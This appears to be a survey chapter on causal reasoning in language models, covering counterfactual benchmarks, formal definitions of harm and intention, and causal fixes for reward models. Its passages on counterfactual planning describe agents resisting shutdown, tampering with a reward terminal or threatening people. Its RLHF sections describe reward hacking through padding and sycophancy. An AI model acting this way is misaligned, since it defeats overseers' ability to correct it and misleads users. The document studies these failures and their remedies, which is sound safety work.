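*CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) gives language models a complete structural causal model of up to ten variables, written as code. The language model must work out the value of every variable after an intervention or in a counterfactual. In one set of questions, the variables have meaningless four-letter names, so subject knowledge doesn't help. GPT-5.5 answered 44.73 per cent of these correctly. This score isn't comparable with scores on yes-or-no questions, because a single wrong variable makes the whole answer wrong. The prompt contained all the causal information needed, so the errors came from misapplying it.

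Training can improve a model's performance on these questions. Researchers can check the answer to every question by running the code. Astorga and colleagues had a small model with 3 billion parameters attempt questions and trained it on its correct solutions, starting with two variables and working up to eight. Its score on new questions with meaningless variable names rose from 14.73 to 39.18 per cent. It also improved on causal models with medical variables, causal models described in ordinary language, and problems from outside sources, none of which were in this training. The improvement is therefore unlikely to come only from patterns in the training questions, as it could with CLadder. However, the improvement did not carry over fully. The trained model scored 31.07 per cent on questions with medical variables, compared with 60.88 per cent for GPT-5.5.

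In a test called CausalARC, a language model sees a few pairs of grids and has to infer the causal model, which is the hidden rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. In the counterfactual version, it must predict how the second grid would have looked if somebody had altered the first. Maasch, Kalantari and Khezeli, in *Stress-Testing Reasoning with Causal World Models*, found that 11 of 17 models were at least as accurate when the examples included solved counterfactuals. This is weak evidence that models learn from such examples, because the count includes ties and the test used only six tasks.

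### Stated causes without probabilities

Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, gave more than 20 language models questions that 48 students had answered in an earlier experiment. Each question described two independent causes of one effect, said which of these had occurred, and asked how likely something else was on a scale from 0 to 100. The questions did not give exact probabilities for how common or strong the causes were, as real problems seldom do, so they had no single correct answer. But a person's answers could still be consistent or inconsistent with one another.

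Suppose either rain or a sprinkler can wet a lawn. If the lawn is wet, learning that the sprinkler was on makes rain less likely, because the sprinkler already accounts for the water. Psychologists call this *explaining away*. If nobody has looked at the lawn, learning that the sprinkler was on provides no evidence about rain. On such questions, the students lowered their estimate of one cause by only about 10 points when they learned that the other was present. They also tended to treat the two causes as related when they had no information about the effect. Most of the models lowered their estimates much more, and most treated the causes as independent.

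The students' weak explaining away may not have been a mistake. Suppose the chance of rain is 50 per cent before anyone sees the lawn. If rain and the sprinkler each always wet the lawn and nothing else can, then given a wet lawn, the probability of rain is 100 per cent with the sprinkler off and 50 per cent with it on, a difference of 50 percentage points. Now suppose that rain and the sprinkler each wet the lawn only 60 per cent of the time, and that something else, such as dew, wets it 30 per cent of the time. The probability of rain given a wet lawn is then 71 per cent with the sprinkler off and 55 per cent with it on, a difference of only about 15 points.

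Dettki and colleagues found that the students allowed more for causes the question had not mentioned, while most models treated the stated causes as nearly sufficient. This is an advantage when the description is complete, but in an accident investigation, where the first report may omit the real cause, it could make a model too confident in the stated causes.

Many models gave less consistent answers when Dettki and colleagues added irrelevant sentences, but step-by-step reasoning often restored their consistency. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed its answers, even when random strings replaced the names of the variables.

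### Answering from a passage

*METER* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) tests whether models can find causal information in a text and use it. It pairs each of 4,145 short passages with three multiple-choice questions. One passage describes a heart patient whose blocked artery went untreated for four hours. The questions ask what cut off the blood supply, what would happen if doctors reopened the artery, and whether less heart muscle would have died if the doctors had found the blockage at the first screening.

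To stop models from answering from memory, Li and colleagues showed three language models pairs of events without the passages, and kept a pair only if none of the three identified an inherent causal link between the events. They did not screen the finished questions this way, so the wording of the options may still give away some answers. The table shows the percentage of questions that people and models answered correctly. The models' prompts contained no solved examples.

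| | Cause stated in the passage | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.8 | 92.8 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 81.9 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5 | 93.0 | 82.2 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.3 | 71.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.0 | 53.5 | 43.3 |

The models find causes in a text almost as well as people do, but they are much worse at working out what a change would do. Model size matters mainly for the harder questions. Qwen3-4B finds stated causes as well as Qwen3-32B, which has eight times as many parameters.

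Li and colleagues found that the mix of errors made by Gemini 3 Flash also changed. It chose true but irrelevant facts about 190 times on the questions about stated causes and about 230 times on the counterfactual ones. It chose claims that the passage didn't support far more often on the counterfactual questions, about 700 times compared with 120, and claims that contradicted the passage or the question about 370 times compared with 50. In the heart patient's case, an unsupported answer might be that reopening the artery halves the risk of death, a figure that doesn't appear in the passage.

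Li and colleagues suggest that models neglect the passage when answering intervention and counterfactual questions, and rely on knowledge from training. Their measurements inside Qwen3-4B support the claim of neglect, since sentences containing the evidence had less influence on its answers to these questions. Reliance on training knowledge is harder to establish, because Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the wrong options before people edited them, and the unsupported ones may be more tempting in the harder questions.

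Li and colleagues also repeated the relevant sentences in a separate part of the prompt. Accuracy rose by 3 points on stated causes, 2.5 on interventions and 4.6 on counterfactuals, so some of the errors came from overlooking this evidence. But Gemini 3 Pro trails people by 18 points on counterfactuals, so pointing out the evidence probably wouldn't close the gap.

METER scores may not predict how well models perform in hospitals or courts. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) notes that METER's passages come mostly from Wikipedia and news reports, not from clinical records or case files. The survey also reports that GPT models have tended to infer causes where there are none, while Qwen models have often refused to infer a cause even when the text contained enough evidence.

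### Starting from a premise alone

Wang and colleagues introduce WhatIfBench, a benchmark of 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. These questions have no single correct answer, so the researchers grade the model's explanation.

1. GPT-5.4 breaks the answer into separate claims and lists the causal links between them.
2. For the *process score*, GPT-5.4 judges whether the answer clearly states each link. The score is the percentage of links that pass.
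3. For the *rubric score*, GPT-5.4 rates the answer from 1 to 10 on each point in a list written for that question. The points include keeping to the premise, explaining the main mechanisms and acknowledging uncertainty.
4. The final score is the average of the two.

| Model | Process score | Rubric score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.94 | 63.31 | 64.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.39 | 54.82 | 59.11 |
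| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.43 | 52.24 | 56.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.78 | 54.50 | 55.12 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.07 | 46.45 | 52.26 |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.07 | 49.92 | 51.99 |

OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models than the ones tested, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so these scores do not show what the best systems of late 2026 can do.

The process score does not measure whether a causal link is true. An answer would pass if it clearly stated an absurd link, such as that without smartphones people would have forgotten how to cook because they would have had no recipes. The rubric score might penalise the claim, but only if GPT-5.4 recognised the mistake. The process score can also be too low. People who checked the extracted links judged about a tenth of them invalid, so an answer may lose credit for a link it never contained.

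A language model used as the judge may also favour models from its own developer. Wang and colleagues repeated the grading with Claude Sonnet 5. The ranking stayed the same, and no final score moved by more than 1.57 points. Final scores also correlated with human ratings at 0.83, compared with 0.94 between human raters. The ranking is therefore fairly reliable, though both judges may have learned the same false beliefs from similar texts. The absolute scores are harder to interpret without grades for answers written by people, who might also score well below 100.

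Wang and colleagues examined the answers that scored below 60. Between 49 and 70 per cent of these, depending on the model, had missing or unsupported causal steps. Drifting from the premise was less common, at 14.5 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 30 to 39 per cent for the other models. A prompt designed to encourage causal reasoning raised GPT-5.5's final score by only 2.63 points.

### When familiar patterns override the question

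A counterfactual question often asks a model to set aside something it has learned. *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Suppose 6 is a prime number. Then is 6 divisible by 2?" Training data supports answering yes, but under the premise the correct answer is no. To reach it, a model has to accept the premise and work out what follows.

Lin and colleagues propose a check that needs no answer key. The model answers a question, changes one of its conditions and answers again, then reverses the change and answers a third time. The first and third answers should match. On school mathematics problems, most of the small open models they tested gave correct answers more often than matching ones. This suggests that the models had memorised some solutions and could not reliably work through a change to the problem. However, a model can pass the check just by repeating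 its first answer.

People make mistakes similar to those of language models. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested 142 people and 46 language models on short everyday scenarios. In one, a pot of soup is on the stove, someone turns on the stove, and the soup gets warmer. People and models usually got this right. When the soup was on the table instead, both often failed to choose "colder", apparently because turning on a stove is so strongly associated with warm soup. Overall, people were right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 90 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. A model's sensitivity to small changes in wording therefore does not show that it reasons worse than people, unless people have taken the same test.

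Language models follow the supplied information most closely when it consists of a few explicit rules, as in the questions about two causes. They depart from it more often when they must extract the mechanism from a passage or when the premise conflicts with a familiar pattern. Even with complete information, they can make errors when the calculation is long, as GPT-5.5 did on the ten-variable causal models. When a question gives only a premise, they have to draw on their training for everything the premise leaves unchanged.

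An overseer can ask a model whether a reported accident would have happened anyway, then test how much the answer depends on the evidence. For example, the overseer can change a decisive detail in the report, such as whether the brakes worked, and ask again. If the answer stays the same when it should change, the model is probably describing a typical accident rather than the one in the report.

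## Harm, intention and influence as counterfactual notions

Whether an action harmed somebody depends on what would have happened without it, so an overseer cannot enforce a rule such as "do no harm" just by looking at what happened. Manipulation raises a similar question, because a system that changes somebody's opinions may do so to gain something or only as a side effect. Researchers have used structural causal models to define harm, intention and improper influence precisely enough for a machine to compute them. The definitions differ in how much they require of a learned model, and all leave important choices to people.

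### Two drugs with the same survival rate

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) consider a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Drug A saves 60 per cent of those who would otherwise die and has no effect on anyone else. Drug B kills the 20 per cent of patients who are allergic to it and cures the rest. The allergy is unrelated to whether a patient would survive untreated. Among 100 typical patients, the results are as follows.

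| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Live, and would have lived untreated | 50 | 40 |
| Live, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 10 |

Both drugs leave 80 patients alive, so an agent that maximises survival has no reason to prefer one over the other. Doctors prefer drug A because drug B kills ten people who would have lived.

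*Counterfactual harm* captures this difference. If utility depends only on the outcome, the harm done by an action a that led to outcome y is

h(a, y) = Σ_(y*) P(Y_ā = y* | a, y) × max{0, U(y*) − U(y)}

Here ā is a default action (in this case, no treatment), y* is an outcome it might have produced, and U is the utility of the person affected, say 1 for life and 0 for death. A patient who dies after taking drug B had a 50 per cent chance of surviving untreated, so the harm is 0.5. Since 20 per cent of patients who take drug B die, its expected harm is 0.1. The expected harm of drug A is zero. Reversing the subtraction gives the benefit, and benefit minus harm always equals the gain in expected utility, which is 0.3 for both drugs (0.3 − 0 for drug A and 0.4 − 0.1 for drug B).

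A harm-averse agent maximises U − λh, where λ sets how much extra weight harm receives. With λ = 1, drug A scores 0.8 and drug B scores 0.7.

Avoiding harm is different from avoiding risk. In another of the paper's examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that is certain to add $10. An assistant that penalises variance never chooses the trade, however risk-averse it is, because the variance includes market swings that would have happened anyway. A sufficiently harm-averse assistant chooses it because the trade can't leave Alice worse off than if the assistant had done nothing.

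### What a trial can show about harm

A clinical trial shows only that 50 per cent of patients survive without the drug and 80 per cent with it, not the numbers in the table. Anyone the drug kills must be among the 20 in 100 who die after taking it. If all 20 would have died anyway, the drug harms nobody. If all 20 would have lived without it, the drug kills 20 and saves all 50 who would have died. The trial is therefore consistent with any harm rate from 0 to 20 per cent, and a larger trial would not narrow this range, for the reasons given in the section on single events.

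Information about individual patients can narrow the range. *What's the Harm?* (2022) derives the tightest possible limits on the share of people a change makes worse off, which tighten further as researchers divide people into more groups. Suppose a blood test splits the patients into two equal groups. The drug raises survival from 90 to 100 per cent in the first group and from 10 to 60 per cent in the second. The overall rates are still 50 and 80 per cent. But the drug harms nobody in the first group, because everyone who takes it survives, and at most 10 per cent of the second, because only 10 per cent would have lived without it. The overall harm rate is therefore at most 5 per cent.

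Richens and colleagues suggest that an agent without a full causal model could use the upper limit on harm in place of the true harm. The agent then never does more harm than its designers allow, but it can be too cautious. With an upper limit of 20 per cent, each drug scores 0.8 − 0.2λ, compared with 0.5 for no treatment. If λ is above 1.5, the agent withholds both drugs, including the one that harms nobody.

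Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any objective that depends only on actions, circumstances and outcomes will favour a needlessly harmful action after some change in the environment, even if the agent retrains. Training an agent to penalise deaths from drug B more heavily therefore doesn't remove the need for counterfactuals. Their proof uses two environments with identical outcome statistics, where the first of two actions does more harm than the second in one environment and less in the other. The objective ranks the actions the same way in both, so it must be wrong in one of them.

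The theorem does not show how common such changes are. It does show that the proposed remedy is limited, because a harm-averse agent cannot determine from outcome data which of the two environments it is in. The agent needs the correct structural causal model, which the paper acknowledges is unlikely to be available in complex domains.

The paper also applies its definition to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, built from randomised trials. The dose with the greatest average improvement was 19.3 milligrams a day. A lower dose could reduce expected harm by 90 per cent while reducing the average improvement by only 2 per cent. But the calculation assumes that one hidden number determines how well a patient does at every dose, a form of rank preservation that the trials cannot confirm.

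### Which baseline to compare with

The amount of harm an action does depends on the default action it is compared with. Drug A harms nobody if the default is no treatment, but it harms 16 per cent of patients if the default is drug B. This is because 20 per cent of patients die on drug A, and four-fifths of them would have survived on drug B.

The right default often depends on who had a duty to do what. If a doctor fails to give a patient the standard drug and the patient dies, the natural default is giving the drug. If a passer-by with no duty of care does nothing, the default is doing nothing, so the passer-by has failed to help but caused no harm. Richens and colleagues treat the default as part of the question and offer no general method for choosing it.

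*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives an example of how the choice of comparison could lead to a dispute. A self-driving car finds a stationary car in its path and steers into the safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. If it had done nothing, the collision would have injured him much more severely. Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved around the obstacle unhurt. The car benefited Bob compared with doing nothing, but if he is right about what he could have done, it harmed him compared with alerting him.

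### When something else would have caused the same harm

Comparing an action with a default can give the wrong answer when something else would have caused the same harm. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, but Eve would have stolen them a moment later. Bob would have lost them either way, so under the basic definition Alice did not harm him. Beckers and colleagues give a military version, in which a drone bombs a refugee camp when a rebel group was about to kill the people in it.

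Richens and colleagues deal with such cases by measuring harm along selected causal paths. To find the direct harm of Alice's theft, they imagine that Alice does not steal the clubs and that Eve still does nothing, as she did in reality. Bob would then keep his clubs, so Alice harmed him.

Someone still has to decide which causal paths count toward harm. In one case, a thief takes $1 from Bob and thereby prevents a better thief from taking $2. In another, a marksman kills a captive painlessly to spare him death by torture. The two cases have the same causal model, but many people would say that the thief harmed Bob and the marksman did not harm the captive. Both acts are harmful if only direct effects count, and neither is if all effects count.

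Beckers and colleagues instead define harm using a default level of utility. Roughly, an action harms a person if it causes an outcome below that level and a different action would have led to a better one. When testing for causation, one may hold other events fixed as they actually were, which gives the expected answer for Alice and Eve. People may disagree about the default level, for instance when a doctor ends the life of a patient in great pain. Beckers and colleagues consider this an advantage because the definition shows where people disagree.

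Richens and colleagues object that this definition counts too much as harm. In their counterexample, an officer doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had tried, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. If we hold the second sharpshooter's inaction fixed, the rescue would have succeeded, so under the definition the officer harmed a soldier he could not have saved. Holding a second threat fixed therefore gives the right answer in the robbery case but the wrong one here. An automatic rule for what to hold fixed gets some of these cases wrong, and letting people choose works only if they choose well.

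### What an agent intends

Harm does not depend on why an agent acted, but intention does. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intention by the outcomes that gave the agent its reason to act. An agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been certain to bring about the same outcome.

In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Suppose the payout is worth 100 to him and the garage 40, so the fire gains him 60 and doing nothing gains him 0. If he were certain to receive the payout anyway, doing nothing would gain him 100, so he intended to get the payout. If Alice's car were certain to burn anyway, doing nothing would still gain him 0, so he did not intend to destroy it. Formally, the test is whether

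E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with Y as it would have been under π]

where π is the agent's policy, π̂ is an alternative, and Y is a set of outcomes with no unnecessary members. Y can contain several outcomes because an agent may have several reasons, none of them sufficient alone.

The definition also covers means to an end. A robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee intends to stay on, because it would not resist if it were certain to stay on anyway. But the definition excludes side effects that the agent foresees but does not need, such as the loss of Alice's car. A rule against intending harm would therefore permit a great deal of damage.

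Intention also depends on the agent's beliefs. In a well-known philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis does not intend this death, because in his model of the world the pedestrian is someone else.

Since researchers can rarely inspect an AI system's beliefs, Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test. They make the outcome certain and see whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent acts optimally under every intervention and changes its policy only when it gains from the change. Other researchers had trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far end. With the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its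 behaviour. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, did change course.

The test is less reliable for language models. GPT-4 told a user with a suspected heart attack to call for help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin, which suggests that it had intended him to get help. But GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, then refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named C-4, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Adding a sentence to the prompt can change more than the outcome being tested, which also weakens the evidence from the aspirin example.

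### Removing the gain from influencing people

A recommender system can get more clicks by making its users' tastes more predictable. Penalising bad changes in taste would require its designers to decide which tastes people ought to have. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose removing the system's incentive to change users' tastes at all. They call a variable *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to do damage by deliberately manipulating it. A user's political opinions are one example.

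A *path-specific objective* gives an action a the score

U(a, Z_ā)

where Z_ā is the course that the delicate variable Z would have taken under a default action ā. An action cannot raise its score by changing Z, because the score ignores the change.

The paper illustrates this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent can push him into a river. An ordinary agent pushes him and collects 10. Under the path-specific objective, the agent evaluates its plans as if the person were still on the path, so pushing him gains nothing and it takes the long way. If he falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way and has no reason to pull him out.

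Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. A path-specific objective removes every such path through the delicate variable, so the agent can't intend to influence that variable, but it may still do so as a side effect. In a simulation by Farquhar and colleagues, users became more interested in whatever topics a recommender showed them. Using a path-specific objective slowed this drift in preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is safe only if unintended influence on the delicate variable is mostly harmless, which is hard to prove.

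Z_ā is also hard to estimate, because experiments do not determine these path-specific effects beyond a single time step. Designers can compute them in a simulator or approximate them, for example by assuming that a user's opinions would not have changed. A wrong approximation still removes the incentive as long as it doesn't depend on the agent's action, but it can make the agent misjudge its plans.

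### Planning in a deliberately altered model

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, applies a similar idea to an agent's whole model of the world.

1. The agent learns a model of its environment that is as accurate as possible.
2. A fixed procedure changes part of that model, producing a *planning world* that differs from reality in a known way.
3. The agent finds the best action in the planning world and carries it out in the real one.

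In one design, an emergency stop button works in the real world, but pressing it has no effect on the agent in the planning world. The agent therefore gains nothing directly by guarding the button.

Another design lets people correct the agent's reward function through an input terminal. Suppose the current function gives one point per paperclip. The agent can make 10 paperclips in the next step, or it can use that step to enter a new function that gives 10^10000 points from then on. If it plans with an accurate model of the world, it tampers with the terminal. In Holtman's planning world, the current function applies to all future steps, whatever anyone enters, so by tampering the agent would only lose the 10 paperclips it could have made.

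The agent may still have indirect incentives to interfere with the stop button. It might plan to threaten people until they help it make paperclips, and the threat would work better if they could not reach the button. It might also dismantle the terminal for scrap metal, since the altered model leaves out only the terminal's signal. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and supplying cheaper metal nearby, but such fixes work only for dangers the designers have thought of.

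### Four meanings of "if things had been different"

The designs discussed so far change an agent's action or a mechanism that its designers have identified. Instructions in ordinary language are less clear. Suppose a bank manager tells an AI system to assess a loan application as if the applicant had never defaulted on a debt. The system has read a newspaper article about the default and has seen the applicant's payments to betting firms. It could interpret the instruction in at least four ways.

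- *Causal.* The system sets "default" to false, cuts its links to its causes, and keeps all the evidence. It then has to explain why a newspaper reported a default that never happened. It may infer a smear campaign and trust the applicant more than it would trust a stranger.
- *Evidential.* The system treats "no default" as a new piece of evidence and cuts no links. It may now doubt the betting payments too, and suspect that somebody stole her identity.
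- *Closest world.* The system imagines the most similar world in which she did not default and no article appeared. This requires a measure of how similar two worlds are.
- *Closest model.* If the default runs through everything the system knows about her, no similar world may be available. The system can instead reason like an assessor who has never heard of her.

The manager probably meant one of the last two. Pearl's three-step procedure gives another answer, because it recomputes everything the default caused. The article disappears, so the system doesn't infer a smear campaign. But the gambling came before the default, so it remains, and the system may refuse the loan because of it. Causal theory cannot settle whether the manager wanted the system to ignore the gambling as well.

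### What a learned model would have to provide

| Notion | What the model must provide | What people must choose |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual harm | What would have happened to the same person under the default action, or limits on it | The default action, the utility and the causal paths that count |
| Intention | The agent's own beliefs and utility, or its behaviour when an outcome is certain | The outcomes to test and the alternatives to compare |
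| Path-specific objective | The course of the delicate variable under the default action | The delicate variables, the causal graph and the default action |
| Counterfactual planning | Predictions in a world with one mechanism altered | The mechanism to alter |

Despite its name, counterfactual planning requires the least from a causal model. It predicts the effects of interventions from the present state and doesn't need to infer anything about a particular past event. Counterfactual harm requires the most, because it depends on individual counterfactuals.

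All the designs that alter or protect a variable require locating it in the model first. As with the cup and the knife, one coordinate of a JEPA's representation may mix an opinion with other things. The labels a probe would need to separate them are harder to get here, because nobody observes opinions directly.

Even with a perfect causal model, designers would still have to choose which variables to protect. If a recommender's designers protect users' political opinions but forget about their sleep, the agent can still gain by keeping people awake.

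## Learning what people value from their judgements

Designers who cannot list everything people care about can try to learn it from people's judgements. Developers of language models already do this by showing raters two answers to the same question and asking which is better. But approval can have several causes. A rater may choose an answer because it is correct, or because it is longer, sounds more confident or agrees with the rater. A system that learns only from the choices may pursue the wrong cause, such as length instead of correctness.

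### How a reward model credits the wrong cause

A *reward model* is a neural network that predicts human approval by giving each answer a score, r. It usually assumes that a rater shown answers y₁ and y₂ to a prompt x chooses the first with probability

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, and an answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73 per cent chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for departing too far from its original behaviour. This procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

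The reward model can go wrong even if raters care only about quality. Suppose raters compare pieces of travel advice and always choose the one with more useful tips. In the training data a tip takes about 50 words, though some writers are terse and others wordy. The reward model counts words exactly but recognises useful tips only roughly. If both counts are equally accurate guides to the true number of tips, with unrelated errors, the best-fitting reward weights them equally. Apart from an overall scale, it is

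r = recognised tips + words/50

The table shows the scores when the model recognises every tip.

| Answer | Useful tips | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 250 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Original with another tip | 6 | 300 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| Original with padding | 5 | 400 | 5 + 8 = 13 |

A language model trained on this reward will learn to pad its answers. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a case with the same structure, in which a hidden variable drives both quality and length. The fitted reward rises with length even when the content stays the same. More ratings would not help, because the misleading correlation is part of the distribution they come from, as Moya, Matlia and colleagues point out in *Selective Tie Learning* (2026).

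### What real raters reward

Real raters may also respond to length itself. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked lawyers to compare legal documents that a language model had written at different levels of quality. The better document was almost always the longer one. For 300 of the comparisons, the researchers regenerated the weaker document to make it longer than the better one, and the same lawyers judged again. The share of choices for the better document fell from 70.3 to 43.7 per cent. This is strong evidence that lengthening a document makes lawyers more likely to choose it, but not that they were biased, because the longer versions may also have contained more useful analysis.

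The evidence on agreement is weaker. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how far answers in three preference datasets agreed with the user. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5 per cent of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. It was often largest where the user was right, but on mistaken moral or interpersonal claims it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Raters in general therefore do not simply like flattery. But a reward model can still learn to reward agreement itself from cases where agreeing was correct, just as it learned to reward words in the travel example.

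Training on the reward can then enlarge a small bias. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how much. For weak training, the share of answers that agree with a user's false belief changes by about

β p(1 − p) Δ

where β is the strength of training, p is the share that agreed beforehand and Δ is the lead in average score that agreeing answers have over corrections. With β = 1 and Δ = 0.4, a model that agreed half the time will agree about 10 percentage points more often. One that agreed 1 per cent of the time will change by only 0.4 points. The danger is greatest where the language model was already unsure.

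### When preferences can be learned at all

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) models the prompt and the two answers as a treatment, like a drug in a trial, and the rater's choice as the outcome. The aim is to predict what raters would choose if shown other texts, and four assumptions together are enough to make this possible.

- *Consistency.* The recorded choice is the one the rater would make when shown those texts.
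- *No hidden confounding.* Nothing unobserved affects both which texts a rater sees and what the rater prefers.
- *Latent sufficiency.* A limited set of features, such as correctness and tone, captures everything in the text that affects the rater's judgement.
- *Latent positivity.* Every combination of those features has some chance of appearing in the data.

Even then, the data determine only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, because adding the same amount to both rewards does not change people's choices.

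Raters who write their own questions can violate the second assumption. For example, medical experts ask about specialised topics, receive answers full of jargon and tend to like them. A reward model trained without information about who is asking may learn to reward jargon for everyone. Assigning prompts to raters at random removes this confounding, but raters still differ, so a reward fitted to their average may suit some groups badly.

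Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the problem with two simulated groups of raters, one judging helpfulness and the other harmlessness. At first, the helpfulness group rated only responses to requests for assistance, and the harmlessness group only responses to attempts to elicit harmful behaviour. Three reward models, all given the rater's goal as input, then predicted each group's choices on the other group's prompts with just under 55 per cent accuracy, little better than guessing. Accuracy improved as more of the training data paired each goal with the other kind of prompt. A model trained to discard information about the type of prompt did best when there were few such pairings, but it could not make up for the missing combinations. The problem is harder with real datasets, which rarely record a rater's goal.

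Correlated features can reduce accuracy even without confounding. In another test, the true reward depended on truthfulness and on following instructions. As the correlation between these two features in the training data rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on similar data fell only from 69.3 to 67.6 per cent. On data where the correlation was negative, it fell from 64.5 to 57.8 per cent. A developer who tests only on data similar to the training data would miss most of this drop. The two features have a natural correlation of 0.63 in UltraFeedback, the public dataset used in this test.

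### Rewards that ignore a named feature

One remedy forbids the reward to depend on a feature that developers consider irrelevant. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, require that

r(T(z)) = r(T(z′))

where T(z) is the prompt and answer as they would have been if the feature, say length, had the value z. Nobody can observe the same answer at two natural lengths, so the method enforces a consequence that can be measured.

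1. Sort the answers into bins by length.
2. Compare the distribution of scores in every pair of bins, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) that is zero when two distributions match.
3. Add the total discrepancy, multiplied by a weight λ, to the usual training loss.

A *conditional* version makes the comparison separately among the answers that raters chose and among those they rejected.

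To test the method on flattery, Wang and colleagues built a dataset in which the phrase "Yes, you are right." opened 80 per cent of preferred answers and 20 per cent of rejected ones. They trained language models on the resulting rewards and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.67 per cent of prompts. The penalty lowered this to 62.64 per cent, and its conditional version lowered it to 19.78 per cent. The measure is lenient, because it excludes a prompt even if 49 of its 50 answers contained the phrase. The users' suggestions in the training prompts were correct, so the experiment tests a verbal habit more than a willingness to endorse falsehoods.

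Matching the distributions can also penalise a correct reward. In the travel example, a reward that counted useful tips perfectly would give long answers higher scores on average, because they contain more tips. Wang and colleagues' derivation excludes this case by assuming that the parts of an answer that length does not affect are also statistically independent of length. Their results on film reviews show that the penalty can reduce accuracy. They trained on data in which every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as music. The conditional penalty reduced the resulting bias from 13.49 to 2.86, but accuracy on reviews that mentioned music fell from 73.98 to 55.73 per cent. The unconditional version raised accuracy to 88.35 per cent but only reduced the bias to 9.52. On restaurant reviews, both versions improved accuracy and reduced bias.

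### Training pairs that alter one quality at a time

Another remedy is to add examples with the combinations of features that the data lack. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version of this called Crome.

1. A language model lists the qualities that should matter for a question, such as accuracy or relevance.
2. It rewrites an answer to make one quality better or worse and leave the rest alone. The better version becomes the preferred answer in a new training pair.
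3. Other pairs receive an unrelated question and the label "tie". Two answers about tax returns are equally useless to somebody who asked how to grow tomatoes, so the reward model must learn that length and polish alone earn nothing.
4. A filter keeps the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and the final model trains on these and the original data.

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. The table shows how often, in per cent, each picked the better answer on the benchmark RewardBench when built on a 9-billion-parameter language model.

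| | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.90 | 97.12 | 97.54 |
| Harder chat | 63.64 | 71.05 | 72.30 |
| Safety | 77.48 | 74.70 | 87.14 |
| Reasoning | 85.88 | 87.27 | 94.39 |
| Average | 81.22 | 82.54 | 87.84 |

Crome had the highest average score in all six combinations of base model and training method, though RRM beat it on harder chat questions in three of them. Crome also did better than RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of superficial change, such as paraphrases and irrelevant text, though it had not been trained on them.

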